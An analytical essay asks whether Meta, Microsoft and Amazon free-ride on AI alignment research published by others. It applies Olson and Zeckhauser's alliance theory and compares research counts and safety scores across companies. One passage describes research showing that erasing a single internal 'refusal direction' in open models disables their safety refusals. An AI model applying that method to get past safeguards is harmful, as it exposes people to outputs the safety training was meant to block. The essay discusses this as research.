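# Meta, Microsoft and Amazon and the burden of AI alignment research

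## The prediction that large members pay most, and the three companies

AI alignment research is technical work on making AI systems, including very capable ones, pursue what their developers and users intend. Among companies, most of the published work comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, two young firms that sell their own models, and from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also build AI and are much richer than Anthropic or OpenAI, but they publish much less alignment research. This is surprising given an old result in the economics of alliances. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, the economists Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) argued that when a benefit reaches every member of a group, whether or not the member paid for it, the largest members will pay more than their share of the cost. Their main case was NATO, where the United States spent a larger share of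 its income on defense than its allies did. Economists have since called this the exploitation hypothesis, because the smaller members exploit the larger ones. If it holds for AI companies, and if "large" means rich, then Meta, Microsoft and Amazon should be among the chief sponsors of alignment research. Both conditions are open to dispute, as is the assumption that alignment research is the kind of benefit the theory describes.

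### The three companies

Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and earns nearly all its money from advertising. From 2023 it released Llama, a family of language models whose weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) anyone could download. Its newer models come from a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. In its results for 2025, Meta (2026) said its capital spending would grow in 2026 because of that division and its core business. Meta earns money from AI mainly by using it to make advertisements more effective, as 王 (2026) points out in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, a Chinese survey of the autumn's company results. Unlike Microsoft and Amazon, it is not chiefly a seller of computing power.

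Microsoft sells Windows, the Office programs and Azure, its cloud computing service. Its AI assistants, most of them named Copilot, have relied heavily on models from OpenAI, in which Microsoft holds a large stake. Microsoft also trains its own models, including the small Phi models and a more recent series called MAI.

Amazon runs an online shop and Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power. Bedrock, an AWS service, offers models from many developers, including Anthropic, in which Amazon has invested. Amazon's own models include the Nova family, which it introduced in 2024.

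People who think these companies should pay for safety usually start from what they can afford. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the companies' forecasts of their capital spending for 2026, which are about $220 billion for Amazon, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta. Most of that money goes to data centers and the equipment inside them, so it doesn't measure research budgets, but it does show the scale of the companies' spending. One percent of the combined figure would be more than $5 billion. Sales are similarly large. *Net sales increased 20% year-over-year* (Amazon, 2026) reports sales of $200.6 billion for the second quarter alone. Cash is tighter than these numbers suggest. By 王's figures, Amazon spent about $33.5 billion more than it took in during the third quarter and Meta about $2.1 billion more, while Microsoft had some $18.6 billion left over.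 However, Amazon's and Meta's shortfalls come from how much they have chosen to build.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a legal study of insurance for AI developers, examines which developers could survive an unexpected $20 billion damages bill. Failure looked extremely unlikely for Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet, each with net assets in the hundreds of billions. It looked quite plausible for many of the startups, at least on their finances in mid-2025.

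Another argument is based on responsibility. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) warn that treating safety as everyone's concern must not excuse the leading developers, since they have disproportionate power over how AI develops. Some proposals also specify how much to spend. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) cites a 2024 call by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Such arguments concern what companies can afford or what they owe, whereas the economic theory starts with what each company would itself gain from the research.

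### Published research as a public good

A public good, such as clean air, benefits everyone in a group whether or not they paid, and one member's use doesn't leave less for the others. Published alignment research is close to a public good. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described an early form of it in 2017. Firms have refined it extensively since, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that it and its descendants remain central to the most capable systems. A company can read the original paper and apply the method without leaving less for others or owing anything to the people who ran the first experiments.

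If a company keeps a finding to itself, rivals get no use from it. The inputs to research are also private goods, since a chip or a skilled researcher working for one laboratory is not working for another. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish these resources from the knowledge they produce, and argue that even knowledge protected as intellectual property tends eventually to influence practice across the field. They also note that some safety methods make models more capable, which gives a company a reason to keep those methods to itself. Alignment research therefore resembles a public good most closely when it is published and gives no company a commercial lead.

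Testing has the same economics as the research itself. The builder of a good benchmark, a standard set of tasks for measuring models, pays for expert evaluators, validation and checks that the answers have not leaked into training data. Once the benchmark is public, other researchers, regulators and business customers all rely on it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) concludes that private companies will build too few good benchmarks without public money or a joint industry effort. An earlier proposal, *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), makes a similar case about training data that helps make models safer, because each developer has a reason to wait for someone else to collect it. It sensibly adds that the strength of this incentive to wait depends on how much customers reward safe products.

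Companies also share the intended benefit of the research, a lower chance of disaster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a catastrophe at any one laboratory as destroying what every laboratory has at stake. A laboratory that speeds up adds to the danger for all of them but considers only its own share of the harm, which is a third when there are three identical laboratories. The model is about speed and holds safety effort fixed, but the same arithmetic applies to research that reduces the danger. If one of the three laboratories pays for research that makes a catastrophe less likely everywhere, its rivals receive two thirds of the benefit to the industry, and the public benefits as well.

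Free-riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it. An AI company that free-rides might spend its own research money on work it can sell, and make its powerful models behave with methods that other laboratories worked out and published. It would also gain, as everyone does, when those laboratories reduce the risk of an accident that would turn the public and regulators against the whole industry. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that there are strong advantages to being first in capability, whereas discoveries about safety help even those who lag behind, an asymmetry that makes free-riding attractive.

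A company can free-ride on others' alignment research without bad faith or even a decision to do so. This can happen if, each time a manager chooses between two projects, the one whose benefits stay inside the company looks better. A short list of publications does not prove free-riding, because a company may do the work and keep it private.

Economists would expect the problem to be worse for some kinds of safety work than for others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that competition already rewards firms for fixing frequent, visible faults, such as a chatbot inventing facts, because the fixes would win customers. It predicts a shortfall in exploratory research, which has high upfront costs and results that spill over to everyone, and in work on rare catastrophes, which brings no reliable market advantage. Much alignment research on very capable systems is exploratory. Private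 benefits such as winning customers weaken the prediction that large members pay most, and *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) examines which research those benefits favor.

### Olson and Zeckhauser's model

The theory came from an effort to find an argument that would persuade the other NATO countries to spend more on the common defense. Zeckhauser (2015), in *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons*, recalls that he and Olson had this task at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in the summer of 1965. They instead explained why those countries would not spend more, which disappointed their superiors.

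Olson and Zeckhauser assume that each country in an alliance looks after its own interest. A country on its own buys defense up to the point where one more unit is worth exactly what it costs. In an alliance, its allies' forces protect it too, for free, so it buys at most the difference between the defense it wants and what they supply. Free defense also leaves it better off, much as extra income would, and it may spend some of the saving on more defense, but it normally buys less than it would have bought alone. Its allies make the same calculation. Olson and Zeckhauser draw a "reaction curve" for each country, showing how much it will supply for every amount the others might supply. Where the curves cross, no country wants to change how much it supplies.

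Their simplest illustration has two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Defense costs both the same, but Big Atlantis values it more and would buy more on its own. Suppose they form an alliance and each keeps buying what it bought before. Together they now have more defense than either wants at that price, so both cut back. Big Atlantis stops cutting when the total falls to the amount it would have bought alone. That is still more than Little Atlantis would pay for, so Little Atlantis buys nothing, and the only stable outcome is that Big Atlantis pays for everything.

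Suppose the countries are instead two AI companies, A and B, and the defense is alignment research that both can use. Let Q be the total amount of research, whoever pays for it, and let each unit cost 1. Company A values the total at 10·ln(Q) and company B at 4·ln(Q), where ln is the natural logarithm, which rises more and more slowly as Q grows. One more unit is then worth about 10/Q to A and 4/Q to B. If each company were the only buyer, A would buy 10 units, the point where 10/Q equals the cost of 1, and B would buy 4.

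Now suppose A and B can use each other's research. If they kept to their old plans, there would be 14 units, and one more would be worth only about 0.71 to A and 0.29 to B, less than it costs, so both cut back. A wants a total of 10 and will make up any shortfall. B wants a total of 4 and will buy nothing once A has bought that much. They can't settle on 6 from A and 4 from B, because at a total of 10 the last unit B buys is worth only 0.4 to B. B drops that unit and then the next, and A replaces each one, until A buys 10 and B buys nothing.

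The two companies together do best at 14 units of research. One more unit is worth 10/Q to one and 4/Q to the other, or 14/Q to the pair, which equals its cost of 1 when Q is 14. The table compares the outcomes. "Net gain" is the value a company gets from all the research it can use, minus what it pays.

| | A buys | B buys | Research available | A's net gain | B's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
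| Each on its own | 10 | 4 | 10 to A, 4 to B | 13.0 | 1.5 |
| Sharing results, each choosing for itself | 10 | 0 | 10 to both | 13.0 | 9.2 |
| Joint optimum, with costs split 10 to 4 | 10 | 4 | 14 to both | 16.4 | 6.6 |

The burden is unequal because A pays the whole cost but gets only 10/14 of the benefit, about 71 percent. B gets the rest for nothing. A also funds only 10 units of research, when 14 would be best for the pair. At 10 units, one more would cost 1 and be worth 1.4 to the pair, but A's share of that value is 1 and B's is 0.4, so neither gains by paying for it.

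The bottom row shows why exhortation fails with B. Paying its proportional share would leave B with 6.6, compared with 9.2 from free-riding, even though the pair as a whole would gain. A narrower bargain could work, in which A still buys the 10 units it would buy anyway and the companies split the cost of only the 4 extra units, in the ratio 10 to 4. A would pay about 2.9 for research worth 3.4 to it, and B about 1.1 for research worth 1.3. Olson and Zeckhauser recommend arrangements of this type, in which members share the cost of every additional unit just as they share its benefits. They thought changing incentives was more promising than moral appeals, because bad attitudes do not cause the low contributions in their model.

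One side pays everything in this example because, like the simple Atlantis case, it ignores the effect of free supplies on a member's wealth. Including that effect makes the split less lopsided, but still disproportionate. Suppose Big Atlantis has exactly twice the population and national income of Little Atlantis, people in both are equally rich and have the same tastes, and Big Atlantis supplies exactly twice as much defense. Both countries enjoy the same total, but another unit protects twice as many people in Big Atlantis, so it is worth twice as much there at the same cost. This arrangement cannot last because Big Atlantis will want to add defense, Little Atlantis will want to cut it, or both.

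Olson and Zeckhauser doubt that it would help the large member to threaten to stop paying. The threat is hard to believe because the large member loses most if the good disappears, and it has little to gain because even a cooperative small partner can add only a little. They allow for exceptions to the prediction that large members pay most, mainly where contributing brings a member private benefits and where the danger is so grave that nobody cuts back when an ally does more. They find no such exception to the claim that supply will be too low.

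### What "larger" means

The example doesn't specify the size of either company. A might be a startup and B a company fifty times as rich. A is the one that pays because of the number 10 in front of its logarithm. This matches the original paper, where Olson and Zeckhauser define the "larger" members as "those that place a higher absolute value on the public good". "Absolute" value here is the good's total worth to the member, rather than its worth per citizen or per dollar of income. We can call this value the member's stake.

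Wealth usually raises a member's stake, but other things do as well. Olson and Zeckhauser mention a border with the enemy, long frontiers and ideology. They also consider two allies with the same national income, one of which worries more about the common enemy. The more worried country counts as the larger one, and in the model it pays a share of the cost even greater than its share of the benefit. Concluding that the wealthiest member has the largest stake therefore requires assuming that other things are equal. Zeckhauser keeps this assumption in his later summary, where a player twice as big benefits twice as much if matters such as the level of threat and income per person are the same.

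### The NATO test

Nobody can observe a country's stake directly, so Olson and Zeckhauser used gross national product as a proxy. They ranked fourteen NATO members by their 1964 national product and by the percentage of it that went to defense. If every member paid in proportion to its income, the two rankings would be unrelated. They predicted that larger economies would spend a larger percentage on defense, not just more dollars.

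The United States had the largest national product, $569 billion, and spent 9.0 percent of it on defense. Luxembourg had the smallest of the countries included, about half a billion dollars, and spent 1.7 percent. Britain spent 7.0 percent, France 6.7 and Germany 5.5, while Belgium and Denmark spent less than 4. The Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was .490, significant at the 5 percent level in a one-tailed test. Figures for 1960 gave a stronger correlation, .635. The pattern held after controlling for income per person, so it did not arise because larger members also had richer citizens. Iceland was left out, and including it would have slightly strengthened the correlation because it ranked last on both measures.

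With only fourteen countries, individual cases affect the result a good deal. Portugal had the second-smallest economy on the list and the second-highest defense share, 7.7 percent, while it was fighting to keep its colonies. The correlation in the 1964 table rises to about .73 without Portugal and falls to about .19 without the United States and Luxembourg, the largest and smallest economies. The test supports the prediction, but much of that support comes from the contrast between those two countries.

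Better evidence comes from a case where the model implies the opposite pattern. NATO members paid for common supply depots and pipelines by a negotiated formula, so that each paid a fixed percentage of any addition. Under the model, large members have no reason to overpay when costs are shared this way. Smaller members in fact paid proportionally more, with a correlation of −.538 between national income and the percentage of it that went to these facilities. Many of the facilities were on the smaller members' soil and earned them foreign currency, which probably contributed. At the United Nations, where members had assigned quotas but did not always pay them, larger economies came closer to meeting or exceeding theirs, with a correlation of .404 across 97 countries. The results for foreign aid were clear in the data for 1960 but not statistically significant in the data for 1962.

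A similar test on AI companies would need a proxy for how much each company values alignment research. Capital spending is the most obvious candidate. Fitzgerald's table puts Alphabet's at $195–205 billion for 2026, between Amazon's and Microsoft's, with Meta's fourth. If capital spending is as good a proxy for companies as national product was for countries, the prediction is that all four devote a larger fraction of their resources to alignment research than smaller developers such as Anthropic do.

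## The case that the three companies break the prediction

The opposite has happened, judging by the published record. In the most recent count, Meta has about a fifth as many publications on extreme risks from AI as Anthropic, which started only in 2021. One scorecard rates Microsoft's safety research below Meta's. Neither the count nor the scorecard includes Amazon.

If "large" means rich, this looks bad for Olson and Zeckhauser's prediction. Meta has contributed less, both in proportion to its size and in absolute terms. Cost is a poor excuse. If each of Anthropic's 46 publications cost $10 million, the total would be $460 million, about a third of one percent of what Meta plans to spend on capital projects in 2026. If they cost ten times as much, Meta could still have paid for all of them with about 3 percent of that budget. Microsoft and Amazon plan to spend even more than Meta.

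Nobody seems to have used these companies to test the exploitation hypothesis, but several people have made parts of the argument. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a website that tracked AI companies' safety practices, comes closest. His *List of AI safety papers from companies 2023 2024* describes good safety research as a positive externality, a benefit to people who didn't pay for it. He hoped that a public tally would give companies more reason to produce such research. He also thought that a smaller company should get more credit for publishing the same amount, but he found size too hard to measure and didn't adjust for it.

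Center for AI Policy's *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* makes a narrower complaint about Microsoft's 40-page report on its responsible AI work. "Responsible AI" usually means policies, reviews and tools that deal with harms of products in use, such as bias and privacy loss. The Center, an advocacy group, thought some of the research in the report, such as a study of when code suggestions help programmers most, was closer to market research. The report did not contain the words "catastrophe" or "weapon".

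### The count of extreme-risk research

The main evidence comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Twice a year, it asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies on safety, using evidence collected by its staff. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, includes a count of the research publications relevant to extreme risks that each company released from January 2023 through May 2026.

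| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to May) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together produced 114 of the 127 publications, or 90 percent. Meta produced 7 percent, and xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral produced none. The panel gave Meta a D+ overall, which was still the fourth-best grade among the nine companies in the Index.

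The count covers extreme-risk safety research, meaning published technical work that could help avert large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI. This category is wider than alignment research, because it includes work against misuse, and much narrower than responsible AI. It includes mechanistic interpretability (working out what the parts of a neural network compute), scalable oversight (supervising models on tasks that people can't easily check), unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model), and tests for dangerous capabilities. It also includes work on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study the fault. Substantial tools, code and data count too, though nearly all of them were released with a paper. The count excludes research aimed at making models more capable, papers on hallucinations, and the model cards that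 companies publish to describe their products.

Stein-Perlman built most of this dataset for his own site, covering publications up to July 2025. Future of Life Institute staff then added later publications and five more companies. The comparison of Meta with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI therefore depends heavily on his judgment of what is relevant. In the post that introduced the collection, he called the spreadsheet unreliable and his choices about what to include "somewhat inconsistent". He also mostly ignored papers that companies wrote with outside researchers, an omission he described as "pretty bad", so the dataset would understate the output of a company that does much of its safety work with universities.

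Still, the count would have to be missing 19 Meta papers for Meta to match OpenAI, and 37 for it to match Anthropic. The changes in Meta's figures, from five to one to three, are too small to mean much.

Microsoft and Amazon are missing because of how the Institute chose its companies. It looked mainly for developers that have released the most capable models, or that did so in the past and still invest in new ones. It consulted a public leaderboard in April 2026 and wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Microsoft's and Amazon's own models presumably didn't rank high enough, so the companies' absence isn't evidence about their research.

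Stein-Perlman did rate Microsoft, but he never scored Amazon. In July 2025 he scored seven companies on "boosting safety research" on his website, AI Lab Watch. Anthropic got 68 percent, Google DeepMind 56, OpenAI 37, Meta 28, Microsoft 15, DeepSeek 8 and xAI 0. He apparently lowered Meta to 25 and Microsoft to 13 in a later version, and he stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

Besides publishing research, a company could earn credit toward these percentages by mentoring outside safety researchers or giving them deep access to its models. DeepSeek got 8 percent despite having no publications in the Institute's count, probably because anyone can download and examine its models. The same may explain some of Meta's score. Stein-Perlman called the scores and weights largely judgment calls, and in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* he wrote that he didn't "feel great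 about the numbers". Microsoft's 15 percent can't be converted into a number of papers and is best read as a well-informed observer's opinion that the company does little of this work.

The evidence that the three companies break the prediction is therefore uneven. It consists of a count for Meta, one person's rating for Microsoft, and for Amazon only the company's absence from lists whose makers weren't looking for it.

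### Papers against money

Capital spending, as in Fitzgerald's forecasts for 2026, is a crude measure of what a company could spend on research. Sales are an even cruder measure for Amazon, because they include its vast retail business. Research spending would be the natural measure, but company accounts usually combine safety work with all other research and development in one total. By all of these measures, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta are far larger than Anthropic or OpenAI.

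Among the four companies with the most publications, Google is the largest and Meta the second largest, while the order of OpenAI and Anthropic depends on how size is measured. Ranked by publications, the order is Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta. The Spearman correlation between size and publications, the statistic Olson and Zeckhauser used for NATO, is −0.4 if OpenAI is larger than Anthropic and 0 if Anthropic is larger. Neither figure proves anything, because four companies have only 24 possible orderings, so only a perfect match would be significant at the 5 percent level in a one-tailed test.

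The result also depends on which small companies are included. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral are much smaller than Meta, and they published nothing that the Institute counted. If all nine companies are ranked in rough order of revenue, the correlation between size and publications becomes positive, at about 0.75. It stays close to 0.7 if the ranking uses publications relative to revenue, which is nearer to the NATO test, because companies with no publications rank last either way. That would pass the 5 percent significance threshold for nine companies. The result is fragile because four of the nine are tied at zero, and adding Microsoft and Amazon with only a few publications each would lower the correlation. Even so, these figures don't support a general rule that large companies publish less. They leave open why two fairly small companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, publish so much more than Meta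 when other small companies publish less.

Google is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that wealth itself leads companies to neglect safety research. It earns most of its money from advertising, as Meta does, and runs a large cloud business, as Microsoft and Amazon do. Yet it has 40 publications in the count, and in 2023 it had more than the other companies combined. Per dollar of capital spending forecast for 2026, Google has about three times as many publications as Meta. DeepMind, which Google has owned since 2014, partly explains this. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* notes that reducing large-scale risks from AI was an important motive for its founders, as it was for those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

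Google's contribution would have to be disproportionately large to support the prediction. But Google has published slightly less than Anthropic with many times the resources, so it also falls short on this measure, though by much less than Meta. Google's yearly publication count also fell from 13 to 9 between 2023 and 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 7 to 20.

### Wider definitions of safety research

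The main objection is that the count leaves out most of what large technology companies call safety research, including work on bias, privacy, factual errors and the security of ordinary products. A wider definition changes the companies' ranking a great deal.

The widest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. For each company, ETO's *AI safety* counts the English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author from that company. Google leads with 363, followed by Microsoft with 326, IBM with 241 and Amazon with 194. Meta is seventh with 124. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in the top ten, which ends with the Chinese company Baidu at 76. Google has 119 of the most highly cited articles and Microsoft has 86. Anyone who saw only this list would conclude that rich companies do most of the safety research, much as the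 theory predicts.

The list needs as much caution as the Institute's. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* explains that the project uses "a very broad definition" covering safety, security and related concerns. A machine-learning model picks out the articles and sometimes includes ones that don't belong, so ETO treats its totals as estimates. An earlier version of the data had about 45,000 such articles for 2018 to 2023, compared with 127 publications in the Institute's count. One Microsoft author among a dozen from universities is enough to credit Microsoft with an article. The period begins before Anthropic existed. Databases of academic articles also tend to miss what companies post on their own websites, which is probably part of the reason Anthropic and OpenAI are absent from the list.

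In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) tried to correct for several of these problems. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They then searched the titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "privacy" and "alignment" and had a language model check the matches. This left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, which they defined to include ethics, policy, privacy and the effects of products on their users. For Anthropic and OpenAI, whose work the academic database covered badly or not at all, they added publications from the companies' websites. They also divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

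After this adjustment Google DeepMind, which here includes the rest of Google, had 969 papers, Microsoft 369, Meta 64, OpenAI 64 and Anthropic 62. These totals cover all generative AI research, so they do not show that Microsoft publishes six times as much safety research as OpenAI. The five companies together had 255 papers on safety and reliability after adjustment. The paper divides these by company only in a chart, which gives no number for any category in which a company had fewer than ten papers, so it is a poor guide to the companies that publish little. If a sixth of Microsoft's papers were about safety, roughly the average for the five companies, it would have about 60, nearly as many as Anthropic's papers on all subjects. But Microsoft may not be near that average, which combines a company devoted to safety research with others that do much else.

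Meta's figure of 64 is almost certainly too low. Strauss and colleagues warn that they collected papers by hand from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites but not from Meta's, and that their sample probably understates corporate research as a result. The sample doesn't include Amazon.

Even with the wider definition, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for their safety and reliability work than any of the six universities. Strauss and colleagues nonetheless object that company research concentrates on aligning and testing models before release and neglects what happens once people use them. Only about 4 percent of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as medicine, finance, misinformation or persuasion. In their view, counting papers on extreme risks gives companies credit for a focus that is already too strong.

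The objection therefore rebuts the broad charge that Microsoft and Amazon do little research on safety in the everyday sense, but not the narrower charge that they do little alignment research. A paper on biased loan decisions does not help anyone keep a very capable model under control, and the question here is who pays for research that does. ETO's totals don't separate the two kinds of work, so they are almost no help in judging whether Microsoft or Amazon publishes much alignment research or little.

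### Who gets counted

Other counts can't settle the matter because they exclude the companies in question. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* found 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. It deliberately left out Meta and Microsoft, on the grounds that the chosen three were arguably the leading developers, with the largest known training runs and the best chatbots, and so were especially well placed to do research on making advanced AI safe. According to a footnote, Meta, Microsoft and the parts of Google outside DeepMind would qualify by some of the same criteria. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* covers the same three companies. Its stated reasons for omitting the others are that they are less important and have no equally convenient list of publications to search.

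These choices are sensible for a project with limited time. But readers who repeatedly see counts of the same three companies may conclude that the rest do nothing, and nobody has tested whether that is true.

The counts also miss papers from companies they do cover. Coding errors caused an early version of *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* to exclude some papers wrongly. After the correction, readers of *IAPS Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, an online post about the work, pointed out more missing papers. According to the reply, the method found a paper only if its title contained certain keywords or the company's website linked to it. Since a careful search overlooked work by the three companies it was designed for, a casual impression of Microsoft or Amazon deserves even less trust.

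### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers all three companies and the leading publishers by the same method, though research is only a small part of what it measures. In July 2023 seven companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, made eight voluntary promises to the White House about the safety, security and trustworthiness of their AI. Nine more companies signed later. Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, then looked for evidence that each company had kept them in documents the company itself had released before the end of 2024.

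OpenAI scored 83.3 percent, Anthropic 80.0, Google 76.7, Microsoft 73.3, and Amazon and Meta 66.7 each. The average for all 16 companies was 53 percent, and Apple came last with 13.3. All six top scorers belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety that Microsoft helped found in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

The companies rank in roughly the same order as on the research scores, but the gaps are far smaller. Out of 30 questions, OpenAI satisfied 25, Microsoft 22, and Amazon and Meta 20 each. Small differences mean little, since the two people who scored each answer disagreed on about a quarter of them before the team discussed the cases. Meta satisfied none of the three questions about protecting model weights, when it was giving its main models' weights away. OpenAI satisfied two of those three, which accounts for two of the five questions separating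 it from Meta.

Only one of the 30 questions asks whether the company advances AI safety research. The others cover topics such as watermarks on generated images, rewards for people who report security flaws, and education for workers. The scorers gave a point for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, so a company with nine papers could do as well on that question as one with 46. The study is good evidence that Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are not unusually careless about their public promises, but it has little bearing on whether they contribute their share to alignment research.

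The table below lists the four rich companies first, in order of their forecast capital spending.

| | Future of Life Institute: extreme-risk publications, 2023 to May 2026 | AI Lab Watch: research score, July 2025 | ETO: broad safety articles, 2019–2024 | Wang and colleagues: White House commitments, to end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | not covered | not covered | 194 | 66.7% |
| Google | 40 | 56% | 363 | 76.7% |
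| Microsoft | not covered | 15% | 326 | 73.3% |
| Meta | 9 | 28% | 124 | 66.7% |
| OpenAI | 28 | 37% | below 76 | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 46 | 68% | below 76 | 80.0% |

Meta trails Google in every column. Microsoft's position depends almost entirely on the definition, since it is close behind Google in the broad count and far behind in the narrow score.

### Research that stays inside the company

All these measures rely on what companies make public. The Future of Life Institute admits that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice, and it is similarly hard to tell whether a company that publishes little safety research is doing little. A company may have good reasons to withhold a safety result. According to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, publication can show attackers which defenses they need to beat, give competitors a method that also makes models more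 useful, or reveal something of military value to foreign governments. Writing a paper also takes time, and an engineer who has fixed a problem in a product may see no point in writing one.

Secrecy also seems to be growing. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that both companies and universities published less generative AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind. They mention reports that DeepMind may be holding papers back for competitive reasons, and also point to its shift from pure research toward building Gemini, Google's main family of models. If Google is holding papers back, the Institute's figures understate its effort by more each year.

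How much unpublished research matters for the theory depends on whether the question is about effort or contribution. Rivals can't use an unpublished method, so it resembles a coastal battery that protects one member of an alliance but not its allies. But if the method prevents a catastrophe at the company that uses it, everyone else benefits too. Unpublished research can therefore count as a partial contribution, and a larger one if the company's own models could do serious damage.

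Unpublished research could reverse the ranking, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also hold work back, so Meta would need much more unpublished extreme-risk research than they have. To catch up with Anthropic, it would have to make up for 37 publications, and more after adjusting for Meta's greater size. I know of no evidence that Meta has this much unpublished work, and I would not assume it.

### Papers, quality and cost

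A count of papers gives a short technical note the same weight as a discovery that changes the field. Stein-Perlman knew this and planned to have safety researchers score each paper, so he could compare the quality of each company's work as well as the amount. He dropped the plan, largely because he expected to struggle to find willing scorers.

Citations are the usual substitute, and they can reverse a ranking. In the data of Strauss and colleagues, Microsoft's 369 papers on generative AI had about 12,000 citations in total, Meta's 64 had slightly more, and OpenAI's 64 had nearly 18,000. These numbers are also fragile. One OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations, appeared in the data only as an earlier version with no recorded citations. Including it would have raised OpenAI's total by almost three quarters. Citations also favor work that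 helps people build better products, which may not be the work that does most to prevent a disaster.

The theory is about who bears the cost, which publication counts don't measure. Olson and Zeckhauser compared what countries spent on defense. One safety paper may need a single researcher and a small model, while another needs a large team and weeks of computing time, so nine publications could cost more than 46. Testing the prediction properly would require knowing each company's spending on alignment research, including salaries, computing power and grants to outsiders, as a share of its total resources.

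Money may not be the main limit either. Stein-Perlman gives most of the credit for safety research to the researchers who do it. In his view, companies help by paying researchers and giving them access to powerful models, and do harm when they make them publish less. He argues that the value of a company's output mostly depends on whether good researchers want to work there. If he is right, part of Meta's low count reflects where people who care about alignment choose to work, and a larger research budget would raise the count only if Meta could persuade some of them to move.

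## What Meta has contributed

Meta also gave away models, a contribution it has often stressed and one that counting papers leaves out. Anyone who downloaded a Llama model could look inside it, change it and test it without asking permission. In a July 2024 open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argued that open models should be safer than closed ones because far more people can examine them, which he thought had also made open-source software more secure. Meta (2025) repeated the argument in its first safety framework, which sets out how it tests its models for severe risks and decides what to do about them. Meta argued that outsiders who assess a released model improve its own risk tests as well as everyone else's.

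There is good evidence that open models help alignment research. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models, including some Llama models. They found that whether a model refuses harmful requests depends largely on one direction in its internal activity, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt. When they erased that direction, the models complied with harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. This experiment requires access to a model's internals, which a chat window doesn't provide. Unfortunately, the same method is a cheap way to disable a model's safety training, and Meta can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

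In his letter, Zuckerberg also gave business reasons for releasing Llama, chiefly that Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's closed models. In Olson and Zeckhauser's terms, that independence is a private benefit. The releases helped alignment researchers, but we can infer little from them about how much Meta would pay for safety alone.

Meta has since retreated from releasing everything. In his July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg wrote that very capable AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* notes that Muse Spark, released in April 2026, was the company's first model without open weights. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its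 first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the more capable Muse Wonder came out in October, Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights.

The company's rules changed in the same direction. In its 2025 framework, Meta said it intended to keep releasing models openly. The corresponding passage of the framework's successor, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, omits that statement and lists model weights among the things Meta shares only where its risk process allows. Withholding weights may well be the responsible choice for a dangerous model, but it means that outside researchers who want to study a Meta model's internals have to use an older, weaker one.

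### Purple Llama

In December 2023 Meta began Purple Llama, a collection of free safety tools. The name comes from "purple teaming", a practice in computer security that combines attackers (the red team) with defenders (the blue team).

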